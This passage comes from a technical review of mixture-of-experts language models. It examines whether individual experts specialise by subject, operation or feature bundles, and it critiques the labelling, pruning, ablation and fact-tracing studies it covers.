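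They then labelled whole experts automatically. They collected about 62,500 short passages and, for each expert, found the 40 in which it made its largest single changes to the residual stream. A language model read 20 of these, along with the tokens that the expert's output promoted, and wrote a one-sentence label. They tested each label by having a language model read 10 more of the expert's top passages and 10 passages in which other experts from the same layer were active, and judge which ones fitted the label. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8.

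| Expert | What it appears to do |
|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 1, expert 57 | Continues chemical and biological word endings, as in "glutamine" |
| ERNIE-4.5, layer 15, expert 0 | Continues phrases after words such as "and" and "or" |
| OLMoE, layer 4, expert 3 | Promotes words from patents and legal documents |
| Qwen3, layer 44, expert 12 | Completes names in Iranian administrative geography |
| OLMoE, layer 14, expert 59 | Completes terms from role-playing games |
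| OLMoE, layer 15, expert 17 | Closes LaTeX brackets |

Some labels were wrong. For example, the label for one expert in OLMoE's last layer was about verbs of achievement and overcoming, but the expert was active before all sorts of verbs, including "pull", "call" and "raise". As a result, only one of its ten test passages was identified using the label. The language model had based the label on a few striking examples and ignored the ordinary ones.

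An F1 score of 0.8 is also less impressive than it sounds, because answering "yes" every time scores 0.67 when half the passages are positive. The positive passages all come from the expert's top 40, so a label can score well while missing most of what the expert does at lower strength.

Herbst and colleagues designed a "trigger-target" experiment to check whether the labels describe real effects on the output. They chose 30 OLMoE experts, ten from each of three layers, and wrote 20 prompts from each label. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the", where the expert should run, and the target is "room", which it should promote. They then calculated direct logit attribution, which multiplies the expert's contribution to the residual stream by the output weights for the target word, after approximating the final normalisation:

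attribution = normalised contribution · output vector of the target word

In most cases, the expert ranked first or among the top eight in its layer by how much it raised the target's score. The top-eight result is weak evidence because OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer, so any expert that runs and raises the score at all must be among the top eight. On prompts written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time.

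Herbst and colleagues call this causal attribution, but they never removed an expert. Attribution leaves out the expert's effects through later layers, and it can't show whether the model would have produced the word without the expert. Attribution and removal should differ least for the LaTeX expert, since no layers follow it. If that expert were ablated with routing held fixed, the result would differ from the attribution mainly because of the final normalisation.

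Herbst and colleagues also use the tokens that each expert promotes to argue that experts don't specialise in broad subjects. They grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far each expert's output differed from the layer's average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The LaTeX expert scored 0.05 with 10 clusters and 0.35 with 5,000. Experts in late layers generally looked far more specialised with the finest clusters, which the researchers take as evidence that these experts perform precise tasks.

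But some increase is expected whatever experts do, because splitting categories can reveal differences that broad categories hide. The broad clusters also aren't subjects. One of the 10 consists of word stems, and one of the 50 of three-digit numbers. Recognisable topics, such as economics, appear among the 1,000. The role-playing expert, which handles a single topic, shows the same pattern as the LaTeX expert, rising from 0.11 to 0.42. So the pattern doesn't show whether an expert specialises in a narrow subject or in an operation.

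### Bundles of unrelated features

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) propose that each expert handles a collection of small, unrelated features. One expert they describe runs both for C and C++ preprocessor directives and for herbs and spices. They call this the superposed specialisation hypothesis, after superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons.

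Text contains far more fine-grained features, such as topics and constructions, than a layer has experts, so each expert must take several. If experts specialise in subjects, the features that share an expert should be related, such as anatomy and disease. Lasy and colleagues give two reasons to expect unrelated features to share an expert instead. First, features that rarely occur together, such as recipes and preprocessor directives, can share weights without interfering much. Second, load balancing may contribute, because balancing over only a few texts at a time pushes the router to spread each subject across many experts.

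To compare the hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that contributed most to each expert's selection. They measured a feature's contribution by its effect on the gap between the expert's router score and the score it needed to enter the top k. A language model described each feature, and an algorithm grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. They then counted how many clusters each expert's 20 features occupied.

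| | Average number of clusters |
|---|---|
| Prediction if each expert has one subject | 1 |
| OLMoE, layer 15 | 10.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b, layer 20 | 11.3 |
| Features assigned to clusters at random | about 16.6 |

The result is strong evidence against each expert having a single subject, at least in these layers. It also shows some coherence, since the features are more closely related than a random set. However, predicting exactly one cluster per expert is a severe test of whether experts specialise by subject, because a broad subject such as medicine could easily cover several of the 50 clusters.

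Lasy and colleagues also looked at routing across 16 parts of the Pile, including legal, scientific and computer texts. For each expert, they divided the share of its tokens that came from each part by that part's share of the whole collection. This ratio equals OLMoE's domain specialisation score divided by the expert's overall rate of use. An expert that runs for every token in one part but only 12.5% of tokens overall would have a ratio of 8 for that part.

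In the three gpt-oss-20b layers tested, most ratios were close to 1, but a few experts had sharp peaks on code or scientific papers. Muennighoff and colleagues emphasise peaks like these, while Lasy and colleagues emphasise the many experts without them. They therefore disagree partly about how many experts in a layer must have strong preferences before the layer counts as specialised by subject.

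RouterInterp explains an expert in words by taking the expert's 45 most useful features and showing a language model passages where each feature was active, including some that used the expert and some that didn't. The model combines these into one description. A second model then uses the description to judge which of 100 passages used the expert, when 15 of them did. Answering "yes" for every passage would score 0.26.

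| Source of the description | OLMoE F1 | gpt-oss-20b F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that most often use the expert | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| RouterInterp | 0.60 | 0.49 |

These scores don't directly contradict the 0.8 that Herbst and colleagues reported, because their test used the passages where an expert had its largest effect, while the later test used any passage where the expert ran. If an expert has one strong role and many weak ones, as some might, a narrow label would score well on the first test but poorly on the second. For 19% of OLMoE's experts, descriptions made with Herbst and colleagues' method were so narrow that they scored zero.

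RouterInterp explains why an expert runs but not what it computes. Lasy and colleagues leave open the possibility that an expert applies the same transformation to directives and spices. They also argue that successful pruning or steering by task shows only that an expert takes part in the task. An expert that often runs on Spanish text may still run mostly on other text.

### Similar vectors, similar experts

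Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, explain routing without assigning experts any roles. If P is the router's matrix and h₁ and h₂ are the vectors of two tokens, then

‖Ph₁ − Ph₂‖ ≤ ‖P‖ · ‖h₁ − h₂‖

where ‖P‖ is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. If two vectors are close together, their router scores must be close too. Wang and colleagues prove a tighter version that concentrates on the directions in which real tokens vary most. The two tokens will therefore usually use similar experts.

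Similar router scores don't imply similar vectors. Suppose vectors have only two numbers, and the router ignores the second. Then (2, 1) and (2, 9) get identical scores despite being far apart. Wang and colleagues say in their abstract that similar vectors are both necessary and sufficient for similar expert use, but their measurements in five models support only sufficiency. Tokens with similar vectors had similar scores, but so did some tokens with different vectors.

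Experts can appear to specialise by subject because different kinds of text, such as mathematics and ordinary web text, tend to produce different vectors and so tend to use different experts. The choice of experts depends on context as well as vocabulary. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" used many of the same experts in everyday and programming contexts, but in later layers the two contexts shared fewer experts.

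The link between experts and subject matter is much less clear within a single subject. Wang and colleagues compared which experts in three mixture-of-experts models processed solutions that 60 models had written to 30 competition mathematics problems. For each solution, they took the smallest group of experts that accounted for 80% of use. They measured overlap as the number of experts in both groups divided by the number in either. Solutions to the same problem by different models overlapped by about 60%, no more than solutions to different problems by the same model. Repeated solutions to the same problem by the same model overlapped much more.

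The way a solution is written affects routing about as much as the problem it solves. An overlap of 60% is still substantial. Two groups of 40 experts would have that overlap if they shared 30, because together they would contain 50 different experts. The comparison counts against experts that serve one problem regardless of how the solution is written, but it doesn't rule out experts for mathematics in general, because all the texts were mathematical.

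Routing can also change once a model starts to write. Wang and colleagues gave Ling-mini, a small instruction-following model, pairs of prompts that differed in topic, style or language. The model used nearly the same experts to read both prompts in each pair. As it wrote its answers, its choice of experts stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and nothing in the prompts predicted which would happen.

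In late layers of gpt-oss-20b, an exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon used the same experts until the model began to answer. Wang and colleagues pruned the last few layers, keeping only the 12 of 32 experts in each layer that a single handwritten paragraph used most. Pruning up to two layers raised the loss on prompts by less than 10%, but raised the loss on answers substantially. An ablation study that measures loss only on prompts could therefore overlook experts that the model needs when it writes answers.

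This convergence weakened when they removed gpt-oss's chat formatting, and they found nothing comparable in an ERNIE model that doesn't write out its reasoning. They suspect that gpt-oss's late layers are already preparing the opening of its answer, which is the same for every question.

### What each account predicts

The geometric account is compatible with the other three because it explains how the router chooses experts but not what they do. Similar vectors might represent a subject, an operation or a mixture of features. The bundle account conflicts with the subject and operation accounts because it implies that no single short description can cover most of an expert's work.

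Some of this conflict arises because the studies examined different things. Lasy and colleagues looked at the features that cause the router to select an expert, while Zhuo and colleagues looked at the features an expert helps to produce. The models also differ. Qwen3-30B-A3B has more experts per layer than OLMoE or gpt-oss-20b, so each of its experts could handle a narrower range of inputs. Ternovtsii and Bilak built a model from very simple experts, and many of them had one clear role. Specialisation may also follow boundaries other than those between experts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* argues this from subject-specific sets of neurons spread across mixed experts.

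Suppose a researcher removes an expert that runs often on LaTeX.

| Account | Where the loss should rise |
|---|---|
| Subjects | Across mathematical writing, including formulas, terminology and proofs |
| Narrow operations | At closing brackets in any subject that uses LaTeX, with the surrounding prose little affected |
| Bundles of features | By small amounts in several unrelated places, such as brackets, recipes and place names |
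| Similar vectors | At tokens whose vectors in that layer resemble those that normally use the expert, whatever their subject |

The geometric prediction is the least specific. It identifies which tokens are likely to be routed to the ablated expert, but not how much the loss will rise at each one. Similar vectors produce similar outputs from the same expert, so removing it should have similar immediate effects on the residual stream. The effect on the loss can still differ because it depends on the correct next token.

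Overall scores would not distinguish these predictions well. If closing brackets make up 1% of a text and the loss at each rises by 0.5 nats, the average loss rises by only 0.005 nats. If an expert instead supports 20 unrelated features, each present in 0.05% of tokens, and removing it raises the loss by 0.1 nats wherever one appears, the average rises by 0.001 nats. Either increase could be mistaken for no effect. The small drops in performance that Engmann and colleagues found after removing single experts are therefore consistent with the bundle account, but also with other experts being able to replace the one removed.

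A better test would measure how removing an expert changes the loss on particular kinds of token. For the LaTeX expert, these could include closing brackets in physics and economics papers, ordinary words in the same papers, brackets in computer code, and unrelated tokens that also use the expert. If loss rose on the brackets in both kinds of paper but not on the words around them, that would suggest the expert performs a narrow operation. If it rose on the brackets and on several kinds of unrelated token, that would suggest a bundle of operations. Removing a matched control expert would help show whether either pattern was specific to the LaTeX expert.

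## Does removing the experts a domain uses damage only that domain?

An expert that runs often on one subject may be used mostly for others, and the model may not need it for that subject at all. A full test would remove a domain's experts and measure the effect on every domain. The closest experiment, on DeepSeek-R1, removed the experts that ranked highly for only one of three domains, and accuracy fell mainly in that domain. But the domain kept most of its accuracy, and the experiment did not remove the experts that several domains share.

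### Double dissociation

Suppose a researcher removes the experts that a model uses most for mathematics, and the model's mathematics score falls from 80 to 50 while its history score falls from 80 to 75. The removed experts may be specific to mathematics, or removing them may have done general damage that affects long calculations more than short answers about history.

Removing the experts used most for history can distinguish between these explanations. Suppose this lowers the history score to 55 and the mathematics score only to 77. Mathematics was then harmed more by the first removal, and history more by the second. General damage alone can't produce this pattern, because the more damaging removal would lower both scores further. Neuropsychologists, who compare patients with different brain injuries, call this pattern a double dissociation.

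The test also needs a matched control, which removes the same number of experts from the same layers but chooses ones that run equally often on mathematics and are also used for other subjects. Randomly chosen experts would not be a matched control, because they would usually do much less of the model's work on mathematics.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), a study of experts trained to be removable, includes two useful checks. As a control, it removes the same number of other experts from the same layers. It also reports general-knowledge scores separately for subjects close to the target and for all other subjects.

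### Keeping a domain's experts and deleting the rest

Most of the evidence comes from the opposite experiment, pruning, in which researchers score the experts on text from one domain, keep the best and delete the others. If the model stays about as accurate in that domain, the kept experts are nearly sufficient for it, together with the attention layers and any shared experts. But the model may not need them, since the deleted experts might have been able to replace them.

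Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, pruned DeepSeek-R1 this way. For each domain they took 25 sample problems along with the model's own answers, and gave every expert the score

S = Σ g(x) ‖E(x)‖ · (1 − cos(h, h′))

The sum runs over the tokens that used the expert. The routing weight is g(x), and ‖E(x)‖ is the length of the expert's output. The token's vector is h before the layer adds the routed experts' output and h′ afterward, and the cosine between them is 1 if they point in the same direction. An expert therefore scores highly if it makes large contributions at tokens where the routed experts change the vector's direction a lot.

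They kept the 128 highest-scoring experts in each layer. The table shows the accuracy of the pruned models on competition mathematics (AIME 2024), programming (LiveCodeBench), graduate-level science (GPQA), medical licensing questions (USMLE) and tasks that involve operating a computer (AgentBench-OS).

| Experts kept | Mathematics | Programming | Science | Medicine | Computer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
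| All 256 | 77.1 | 63.3 | 70.9 | 92.7 | 40.5 |
| 128 for mathematics | 79.2 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 46.4 | 3.5 |
| 128 for coding | 38.0 | 61.1 | 39.9 | 41.8 | 16.0 |
| 128 for science | 64.6 | 53.6 | 70.1 | 75.9 | 4.2 |
| 128 at random | 8.3 | 21.0 | 35.0 | 57.7 | 7.6 |

Each half nearly matched the full model in its own domain and did worse in every other domain. On mathematics, the coding half scored 38.0 and the random half scored 8.3, so the coding half must contain much of what mathematics needs. In medicine, the mathematics and coding halves both scored below the random half, which suggests that selecting for those domains discarded experts that matter for medical questions. Another random half could score differently, so the medical comparison is less certain than the mathematical one.

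A different selection of experts can work equally well. In *PreMoE*, Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ranked R1's experts using only the router's scores, and counted a selection only when the router strongly preferred the expert. This ranking can differ greatly from one based on how often each expert runs. On code, the least frequently selected expert in one layer ranked first at 59% of the tokens where it reached the top eight, and their method moved it from 256th place to 51st. With the half of the experts they chose for mathematics, R1 scored 79.6 on AIME 2024, compared with 79.2 with Dong and colleagues' half. An expert in only one of these halves can't be necessary for that level of accuracy, because R1 reaches it with the other half.

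Pei and colleagues also chose a single half of the experts for mathematics, science and code together. With only that half, the model scored close to the intact model: 96.4 against 96.6 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, 65.1 against 69.1 on programming, and 70.7 against 73.2 on science. So a half chosen for one domain may fail in another even though a different set of 128 experts per layer could serve both.

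The damage outside the domain also depends heavily on the selection method. R1's science half scored 53.6 on programming in Dong and colleagues' experiment but only 8.5 in Pei and colleagues'. The teams used different sample texts and programming problems, but these seem unlikely to explain such a large gap. A science half's programming score is therefore a poor measure of how much computation the two domains share.

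Removing experts also reduces performance more in some domains than in others. When Pei and colleagues kept only 64 experts per layer, selected separately for each domain, R1 still scored 93.4 on MATH-500 but fell to 45.5 on science and 49.6 on programming. Comparing mathematics with programming after a single removal would therefore reflect this difference as well as any specialisation.

A newer model shows a similar contrast. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (2026) reports the effect of deleting 128 of the 256 experts in each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, using REAP scores calculated mostly on code. Perplexity rose from 5.38 to 5.49 on code (0.02 nats per token) and from 5.20 to 12.00 on general chat (0.84 nats per token). The remaining experts were not quite sufficient for code, as accuracy on MBPP+, a programming test, fell by 4.5 points. Showing a double dissociation would also require keeping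 the experts that chat uses and measuring the damage to code.

Researchers can also test sufficiency in training. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) compares training only the experts selected for a domain with training the same number chosen at random from the rest. The selected experts did better overall, but the randomly chosen ones were good enough in some domains.

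### How many experts domains share

The experts selected for mathematics vary little from one problem set to another. Dong and colleagues ranked R1's experts by average routing weight on four sets of competition problems, and the top 128 in each layer overlapped by more than 84% between any two sets. Random sets of 128 would overlap by 50%. For programming, selecting experts from five sample problems recovered over 90% of those selected from a larger sample, and using 25 problems recovered 99%.

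Stability within a domain is evidence of specialisation only if overlap between domains is lower. Pei and colleagues measured the overlap between R1's top experts for mathematics, science and code. The overlap expected by chance is the number of experts compared divided by 256.

| Experts compared in each layer | Overlap between domains | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Top 128 | 80–86% | 50% |
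| Top 16 | 28–42% | 6% |
| Top 2 | 4–16% | 0.8% |

The top 128 experts for different domains overlapped about as much here as those for different mathematics sets did in the other study. The two studies ranked experts differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, and Dong and colleagues' ranking appears to separate the domains more clearly. Still, a high overlap between mathematics sets could mostly come from experts that R1 uses for everything. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) calls such a group a "standing committee" and includes in it the experts that rank among a layer's most heavily weighted in over 80% of subject areas.

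The highest-ranked experts differ much more between domains, but two domains still share their top two experts 5 to 20 times as often as they would by chance, so these experts aren't exclusive to one domain either.

This layering suggests that removing an expert near the middle of the mathematics ranking should do slight damage in several domains, because that expert probably serves code and science as well. Removing one of the top two is more likely to have a selective effect, but the effect may be too small to detect, since each domain has 116 such experts across R1's 58 expert layers and 115 would remain. A high rank is also a poor guide to whether an expert matters at a given token, as Engmann and colleagues found.

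Two sets of experts can also overlap heavily and still function very differently. Dong and colleagues selected half the experts by frequency and half by total routing weight, and the two halves had about 90% of their experts in common. The half chosen by frequency scored 19.3 on AIME 2024, while the half chosen by routing weight scored 70.1. Replacing about 13 of the 128 selected experts in each layer, or roughly 740 in the whole model, changed the score by 51 points.

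### Removing the experts that only one domain favours

Dong and colleagues also ran the removal experiment. They ranked experts by routing weight for each of three domains and identified those in the top 128 for only one domain. They removed these experts from the otherwise intact R1 and tested it on all three domains.

| Experts removed | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 70.9 | 63.3 |
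| Mathematics only | 67.3 (−9.8) | 69.2 (−1.7) | 65.3 (+2.0) |
| Science only | 79.3 (+2.3) | 59.1 (−11.8) | 61.1 (−2.3) |
| Code only | 78.7 (+1.6) | 71.7 (+0.8) | 55.7 (−7.6) |

(The paper prints the loss in programming as 6.64 points, but its scores differ by 7.64.)

The results fit the pattern of a double dissociation for all three pairs of domains. Removing the mathematics experts hurt mathematics most, while removing the science experts hurt science most, which general damage can't explain. The small gains are probably noise. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 2.3 points is less than one problem, while the loss in mathematics is about three problems.

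The losses are modest, however. Without the experts favoured only in the domain being tested, R1 lost about an eighth of its accuracy in mathematics and in programming. In science, where guessing would score 25%, it lost about a quarter of its accuracy above that level.

The way the researchers selected the experts also partly guarantees that removing them does little damage to the other domains. An expert qualified for removal only if it fell outside the top half for both of the other domains, so it received little routing weight in them. The loss in the target domain is more informative, but Dong and colleagues report no comparison with removing equally many experts that mathematics uses just as heavily but shares with other domains. Without this comparison, the loss could reflect how much of the computation used for mathematics they removed, rather than the experts' exclusivity.

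They don't say how many experts they removed either. If they removed ten per layer, they removed 580 in total and the mathematics score fell by 9.8 points, an average of less than 0.02 points per expert. Results from sets this large are weak evidence about the effect of removing one expert.

The result for code also depends on how the experts are ranked. When Dong and colleagues chose experts by their own pruning score instead of the routing weight, removing the mathematics-only experts lowered the mathematics score by 4.4 points, removing the science-only experts lowered the science score by 12.7, and removing the code-only experts lowered the programming score by only 1.1. Dong and colleagues suspect that the losses shrank because domains overlap more under their pruning score, leaving fewer exclusive experts to remove. That could explain the smaller losses in mathematics and code, but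 the loss in science grew slightly.

Another problem with the science result is that some of the "science" experts may help with multiple-choice questions rather than with science. Dong and colleagues used GPQA both to choose these experts and to test them, and all its questions have four options, unlike the mathematics and programming problems.

Researchers have also measured damage inside and outside the target for languages. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) reports masking experts that only one language uses, then testing the model on school mathematics in several languages. Masking a language's exclusive experts in early or late layers clearly reduced accuracy in that language, particularly in early layers, but had little effect on other languages. Masking exclusive experts in the middle layers made almost no difference in any language. Languages may be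 easier to separate than academic subjects because they differ in most of their words, while mathematics and science share vocabulary and ways of reasoning.

*What Gets Activated* weakened experts instead of removing them, and it measured the effect only within the domain. Its researchers identified domain experts by how often and how confidently the router chose them, and driver experts by how far the model's predictions changed when they perturbed the router's scores. To weaken each group, they multiplied its router scores by a factor such as 0.8. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, weakening the domain experts lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 3.3 points in three models, and weakening the driver experts lowered it by 4.9 to 8.8 points.

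The results fit the view that the experts a domain uses most aren't necessarily those it needs most. But they cover only the domain for which the researchers chose the experts, so they can't show that the damage was selective. The method also has a flaw, because multiplying a negative router score by 0.8 raises it. In mathematics, strengthening either group gave the same accuracy to four decimal places in all three models. Either the effects really were the same or someone copied the figures by mistake.

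### Removing a domain's neurons across all experts

If an expert mixes computation for several domains, removing it will damage all of them, even if some of its neurons serve only one. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* examines this possibility in six models, including OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and GLM-4.7-Flash. For each neuron in a routed expert, the researchers calculated the importance score

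I = √(Σ [p(x) a(x)]²) · ‖w‖

Here p(x) is the expert's routing weight at a token (zero if the expert doesn't run), a(x) is the neuron's activation, and w is the vector the neuron writes when its activation is 1. The sum runs over all tokens in a sample from one domain. A neuron scores highly if it adds large vectors to the residual stream on that domain's text, whether or not they help the model's predictions.

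The samples covered chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese, each as ordinary text and as multiple-choice questions, plus computer code. For each sample, the researchers selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer. Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, depending on the model, while samples from different domains shared 15–24%, and about 6% would be expected by chance.

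The choice of neurons also depended on the format of the text. Neurons selected using ordinary text and neurons selected using multiple-choice questions on the same subject overlapped by only about 35%, averaged over several selection sizes. A set of "mathematics neurons" is therefore partly specific to the kind of mathematics text used to select it.

These neurons are concentrated in certain experts, but those experts also contain other neurons. The researchers looked at neurons that were in the top set for exactly one sample type, and identified the experts where a domain had more of these neurons than expected. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, such experts made up 16% of the total and contained 83% of the domain's exclusive neurons. They received 40% of the expert selections on the domain's own text and 14% of those on other text. Removing them all would therefore disrupt the target domain most but still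 affect the others.

For each domain, the researchers zeroed the top 10% of routed neurons in every layer, rather than whole experts, and then ran that domain's tests. As a control, they zeroed a random 10%. The table shows accuracy for three of the models on programming (HumanEval), school mathematics (GSM8K) and Chinese exams (C-Eval).

| Test | Neurons removed | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | OLMoE |
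|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | None | 87.2 | 98.2 | 37.2 |
| HumanEval | Random 10% | 84.1 | 93.3 | 21.3 |
| HumanEval | Top 10% for code | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K | None | 76.4 | 97.1 | 68.2 |
| GSM8K | Random 10% | 75.7 | 96.6 | 54.4 |
| GSM8K | Top 10% for mathematics text | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| C-Eval | None | 83.4 | 84.4 | 37.4 |
| C-Eval | Random 10% | 80.9 | 82.8 | 34.6 |
| C-Eval | Top 10% for Chinese text | 29.7 | 76.8 | 24.1 |
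| C-Eval | Top 10% for Chinese multiple choice | 26.8 | 37.4 | 24.2 |

Across all six models, removing the code neurons reduced accuracy to at most 0.40% on HumanEval and MBPP, another programming test. Removing either set of mathematics neurons reduced accuracy to at most 1.06% on GSM8K. Targeted removal did more harm than random removal in 94 of 96 comparisons. Both exceptions came from medical questions in Qwen1.5-MoE, where the intact model answered "maybe" to 472 of 500 questions. Its accuracy rose after the ablations only because it began giving other answers.

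The random control shows that it matters which neurons are removed, not just how many. But the researchers tested each damaged model only on its matching domain, so the results don't show whether removing code neurons also affects mathematics, medicine or Chinese. They had already made nine damaged versions of each model and could have checked this by running every version on every test.

There are good reasons to expect damage to other domains. The sets of neurons the researchers removed included some that other domains share. In the smaller sets they used to measure overlap, only 28–40% of a domain's neurons were exclusive to one sample type. This understates the share exclusive to a subject, because mathematics text and mathematics questions count as separate types. General damage could also produce a score of zero. When the researchers removed a random 25% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's neurons,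 its scores on HumanEval, MBPP and MATH-500 all fell below 1%. The importance score would also favour Qwen3's super experts because their outputs are extreme, though they can't explain the similar collapse in OLMoE, which has none.

Random neurons are also a weak control because they contribute much less to a domain's text than its top neurons do. A fairer control would remove neurons that contribute just as much on code but also rank highly in other domains.

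The Chinese tests compare two sets that each contain 10% of the neurons and contribute strongly to Chinese text. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, removing the set chosen on ordinary text lowered the exam score by only 8 points, while removing the set chosen on multiple-choice questions lowered it by 47. So removing strongly contributing neurons doesn't always ruin performance, even on text in the same language. But the contrast concerns format as much as language, and in Qwen3-30B-A3B and OLMoE, removing either set lowered the score almost to the level of guessing. In mathematics, the neurons chosen on multiple-choice questions were as essential for writing out solutions as those chosen on ordinary text.

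### Experts the size of one neuron

Ternovtsii and Bilak found that a single expert can strongly affect one category of words, but in a very different kind of model. It has 76–84 million parameters and was trained only on encyclopedia articles. Each of its experts is "rank-1", meaning it projects the input onto one direction, applies a nonlinear function to the result, and uses that to scale a fixed output vector.

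Researchers chose an expert for each of four word categories and prevented the router from selecting it. They then measured how much the probability of words in that category changed on prompts that called for those words.

| Category | Change in probability |
|---|---|
| Time | −33.7% |
| Places | −23.2% |
| Numbers | 0.0% |
| Connecting words, such as "moreover" | −0.4% |

Ternovtsii and Bilak attribute the two null results, for the number and connecting-word experts, to the router rarely selecting those experts on the test prompts. They may still matter on other prompts. Blocking the time expert together with up to 99 of its neighbours did no more damage than blocking it alone, so the neighbours were not substituting for it on these prompts.

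Each expert was blocked only on prompts for its own category, so the results don't show how removing the place expert affects time words, or the reverse. The two successful removals therefore don't establish a double dissociation. The effects may also spread beyond the category. Blocking the place expert changed the model's predictions more overall than blocking the time expert did (a KL divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions, of 0.51 compared with 0.14), even though place words lost a smaller share of their probability than time words did. Blocking the place expert probably also changed the balance among other words, or among the place words themselves.

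Another of their experiments does include a check outside the category. They replaced the place expert's output vector instead of blocking the expert. The probability of place words fell by 45.8% on prompts about places and did not change on control prompts. This is better evidence of selectivity, but replacing the expert's output could not have affected the control prompts if the expert wasn't running on them.

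These results probably don't carry over to whole experts in larger models. Each of Ternovtsii and Bilak's rank-1 experts can write in only a single direction, while an expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B contains 768 neurons, each with its own output direction, and one in OLMoE contains 1,024. Removing a rank-1 expert is therefore much more like removing one neuron from these larger models than removing one of their experts. Even among the rank-1 experts, Ternovtsii and Bilak judged only about 15% to be clear specialists and about 65% to mix several meanings.

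## Can a single fact be traced to an expert?

A fact is a much narrower target than a domain. When Li and colleagues blocked the experts a model used most for capital cities, they couldn't separate one capital from another. Two studies from 2026 come closer, though neither shows where a model stores a fact. Bandarkar and colleagues removed about 20 experts selected for each question, and GLM-4.5-Air then got 48% of its previously correct answers wrong, but this is the effect of removing all of those experts together. Lu and colleagues found a single expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B that pushes the model towards right answers, but it helps with many facts, mostly about places.

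### Finding experts by comparing languages

Models often answer the same factual question correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. If the router gives an expert more weight in the languages where the model answers correctly, that expert may help the model recall the fact. Bandarkar and colleagues base their method on this comparison, which uses errors the model already makes rather than errors caused by artificially damaging it.

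GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B answered 783 short factual questions, many of them obscure, in 12, 31 or 42 languages depending on the question set. GLM answered 482 of the 783 correctly in some languages but not in others, and Qwen3 did so for 419. Each model got nearly all of its remaining questions wrong in every language.

For each question and language, they averaged every expert's routing weight over all the tokens of the prompt and answer. They then tried to exclude experts with more general roles. They ignored the first and last six layers of Qwen3, and five expert layers at each end of GLM, because routing there depends heavily on the language. They also excluded any expert that was among the 1% most heavily weighted for more than 5% of a set's questions, which eliminated about 5% of all experts. Finally, they subtracted each expert's average weight in the question's language. Otherwise,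 an expert that always runs strongly in Korean would look important for any question the model got right in Korean.

Next, the researchers applied the Mann–Whitney U test to each remaining expert. The test ranks the languages by the expert's adjusted weight and gives the probability that chance alone would place the successful languages so high. If the model succeeds in three languages and fails in three, there are 20 possible sets of three languages that could rank highest. The three successful languages therefore have a 5% probability of ranking highest by chance, which just meets the researchers' threshold of 0.05. With 12 languages and one failure, even a perfect separation has a probability of 1 in 12, so an exact version of the test could never select an expert. Consistent with this, the method found experts for all the inconsistently answered questions asked in 42 languages, but for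 only about two thirds of those asked in 12.

A threshold of 0.05 is lenient for thousands of tests. The layers searched in Qwen3 contain about 4,600 experts, so more than 200 could pass by chance for any question. The researchers therefore also required the median adjusted weights in successful and failing languages to differ by at least 0.005 in Qwen3 and 0.01 in GLM, where the weights in a layer add up to 1. If more than 25 experts still qualified, they kept the 25 that ranked best on the test and gap size combined. They report that most questions didn't need this cap. But GLM averaged 24.0 experts per question on the 42-language set, so many of those questions must have reached it.

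Averaging over the answer as well as the prompt may create a confound. If the right answer is "Homo habilis", those words appear only in the languages where the model succeeds. The method could therefore select experts that process the right answer once the model starts writing it, as well as experts that help find it.

### Removing the experts for one question

The researchers disabled all the experts selected for a question at once, masking them in the routing so that other experts took their places, and asked the question again in every language. As controls, they disabled the experts selected for a different question, or the same number of random experts from the same range of layers.

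| Experts removed | GLM: right answers that turned wrong | GLM: wrong answers that turned right | Qwen3: right answers that turned wrong | Qwen3: wrong answers that turned right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question's own (on average 20.4 in GLM, 16.7 in Qwen3) | 48.0% | 3.9% | 35.5% | 3.4% |
| Another question's | 7.3% | 3.8% | 7.4% | 3.7% |
| Random | 5.0% | 3.9% | 4.4% | 3.2% |

The selected experts make up about 0.3% of each model. Without them, GLM could no longer answer 69 of 381 questions in any language, and Qwen3 could no longer answer 38 of 325. The figures are low when another question's experts are removed instead, so the method rarely selects experts needed for all such questions. Qwen3's three super experts can't explain its losses either, because they are in layers 1 to 3, which the search excluded.

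The two kinds of percentage have different bases because one is a share of right answers and the other is a share of wrong answers. On the questions asked in 31 languages, removing a question's own experts lowered GLM's accuracy from about 45% to 25%. Removing random experts left it at about 45%, because the roughly 70 answers that turned wrong were offset by roughly 70 that turned right.

Neither control is matched for usage. The selection method picks experts that have more weight than usual on that question in the languages where the model succeeds, so some of the gap between 48% and 7% could reflect how much computation the removal disrupts. A stricter control would remove experts that have just as much weight on the question, but whose weight is the same whether the model succeeds or fails in that language.

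The researchers removed each set of experts as a whole, so the experiment also can't show whether any single expert in a set was necessary. They report that most of the experts selected for a question are unique to it, which is hard to reconcile with the totals. GLM's 381 questions produced about 7,800 selections from a pool of roughly 4,500 experts, so many experts must have been selected for more than one question.

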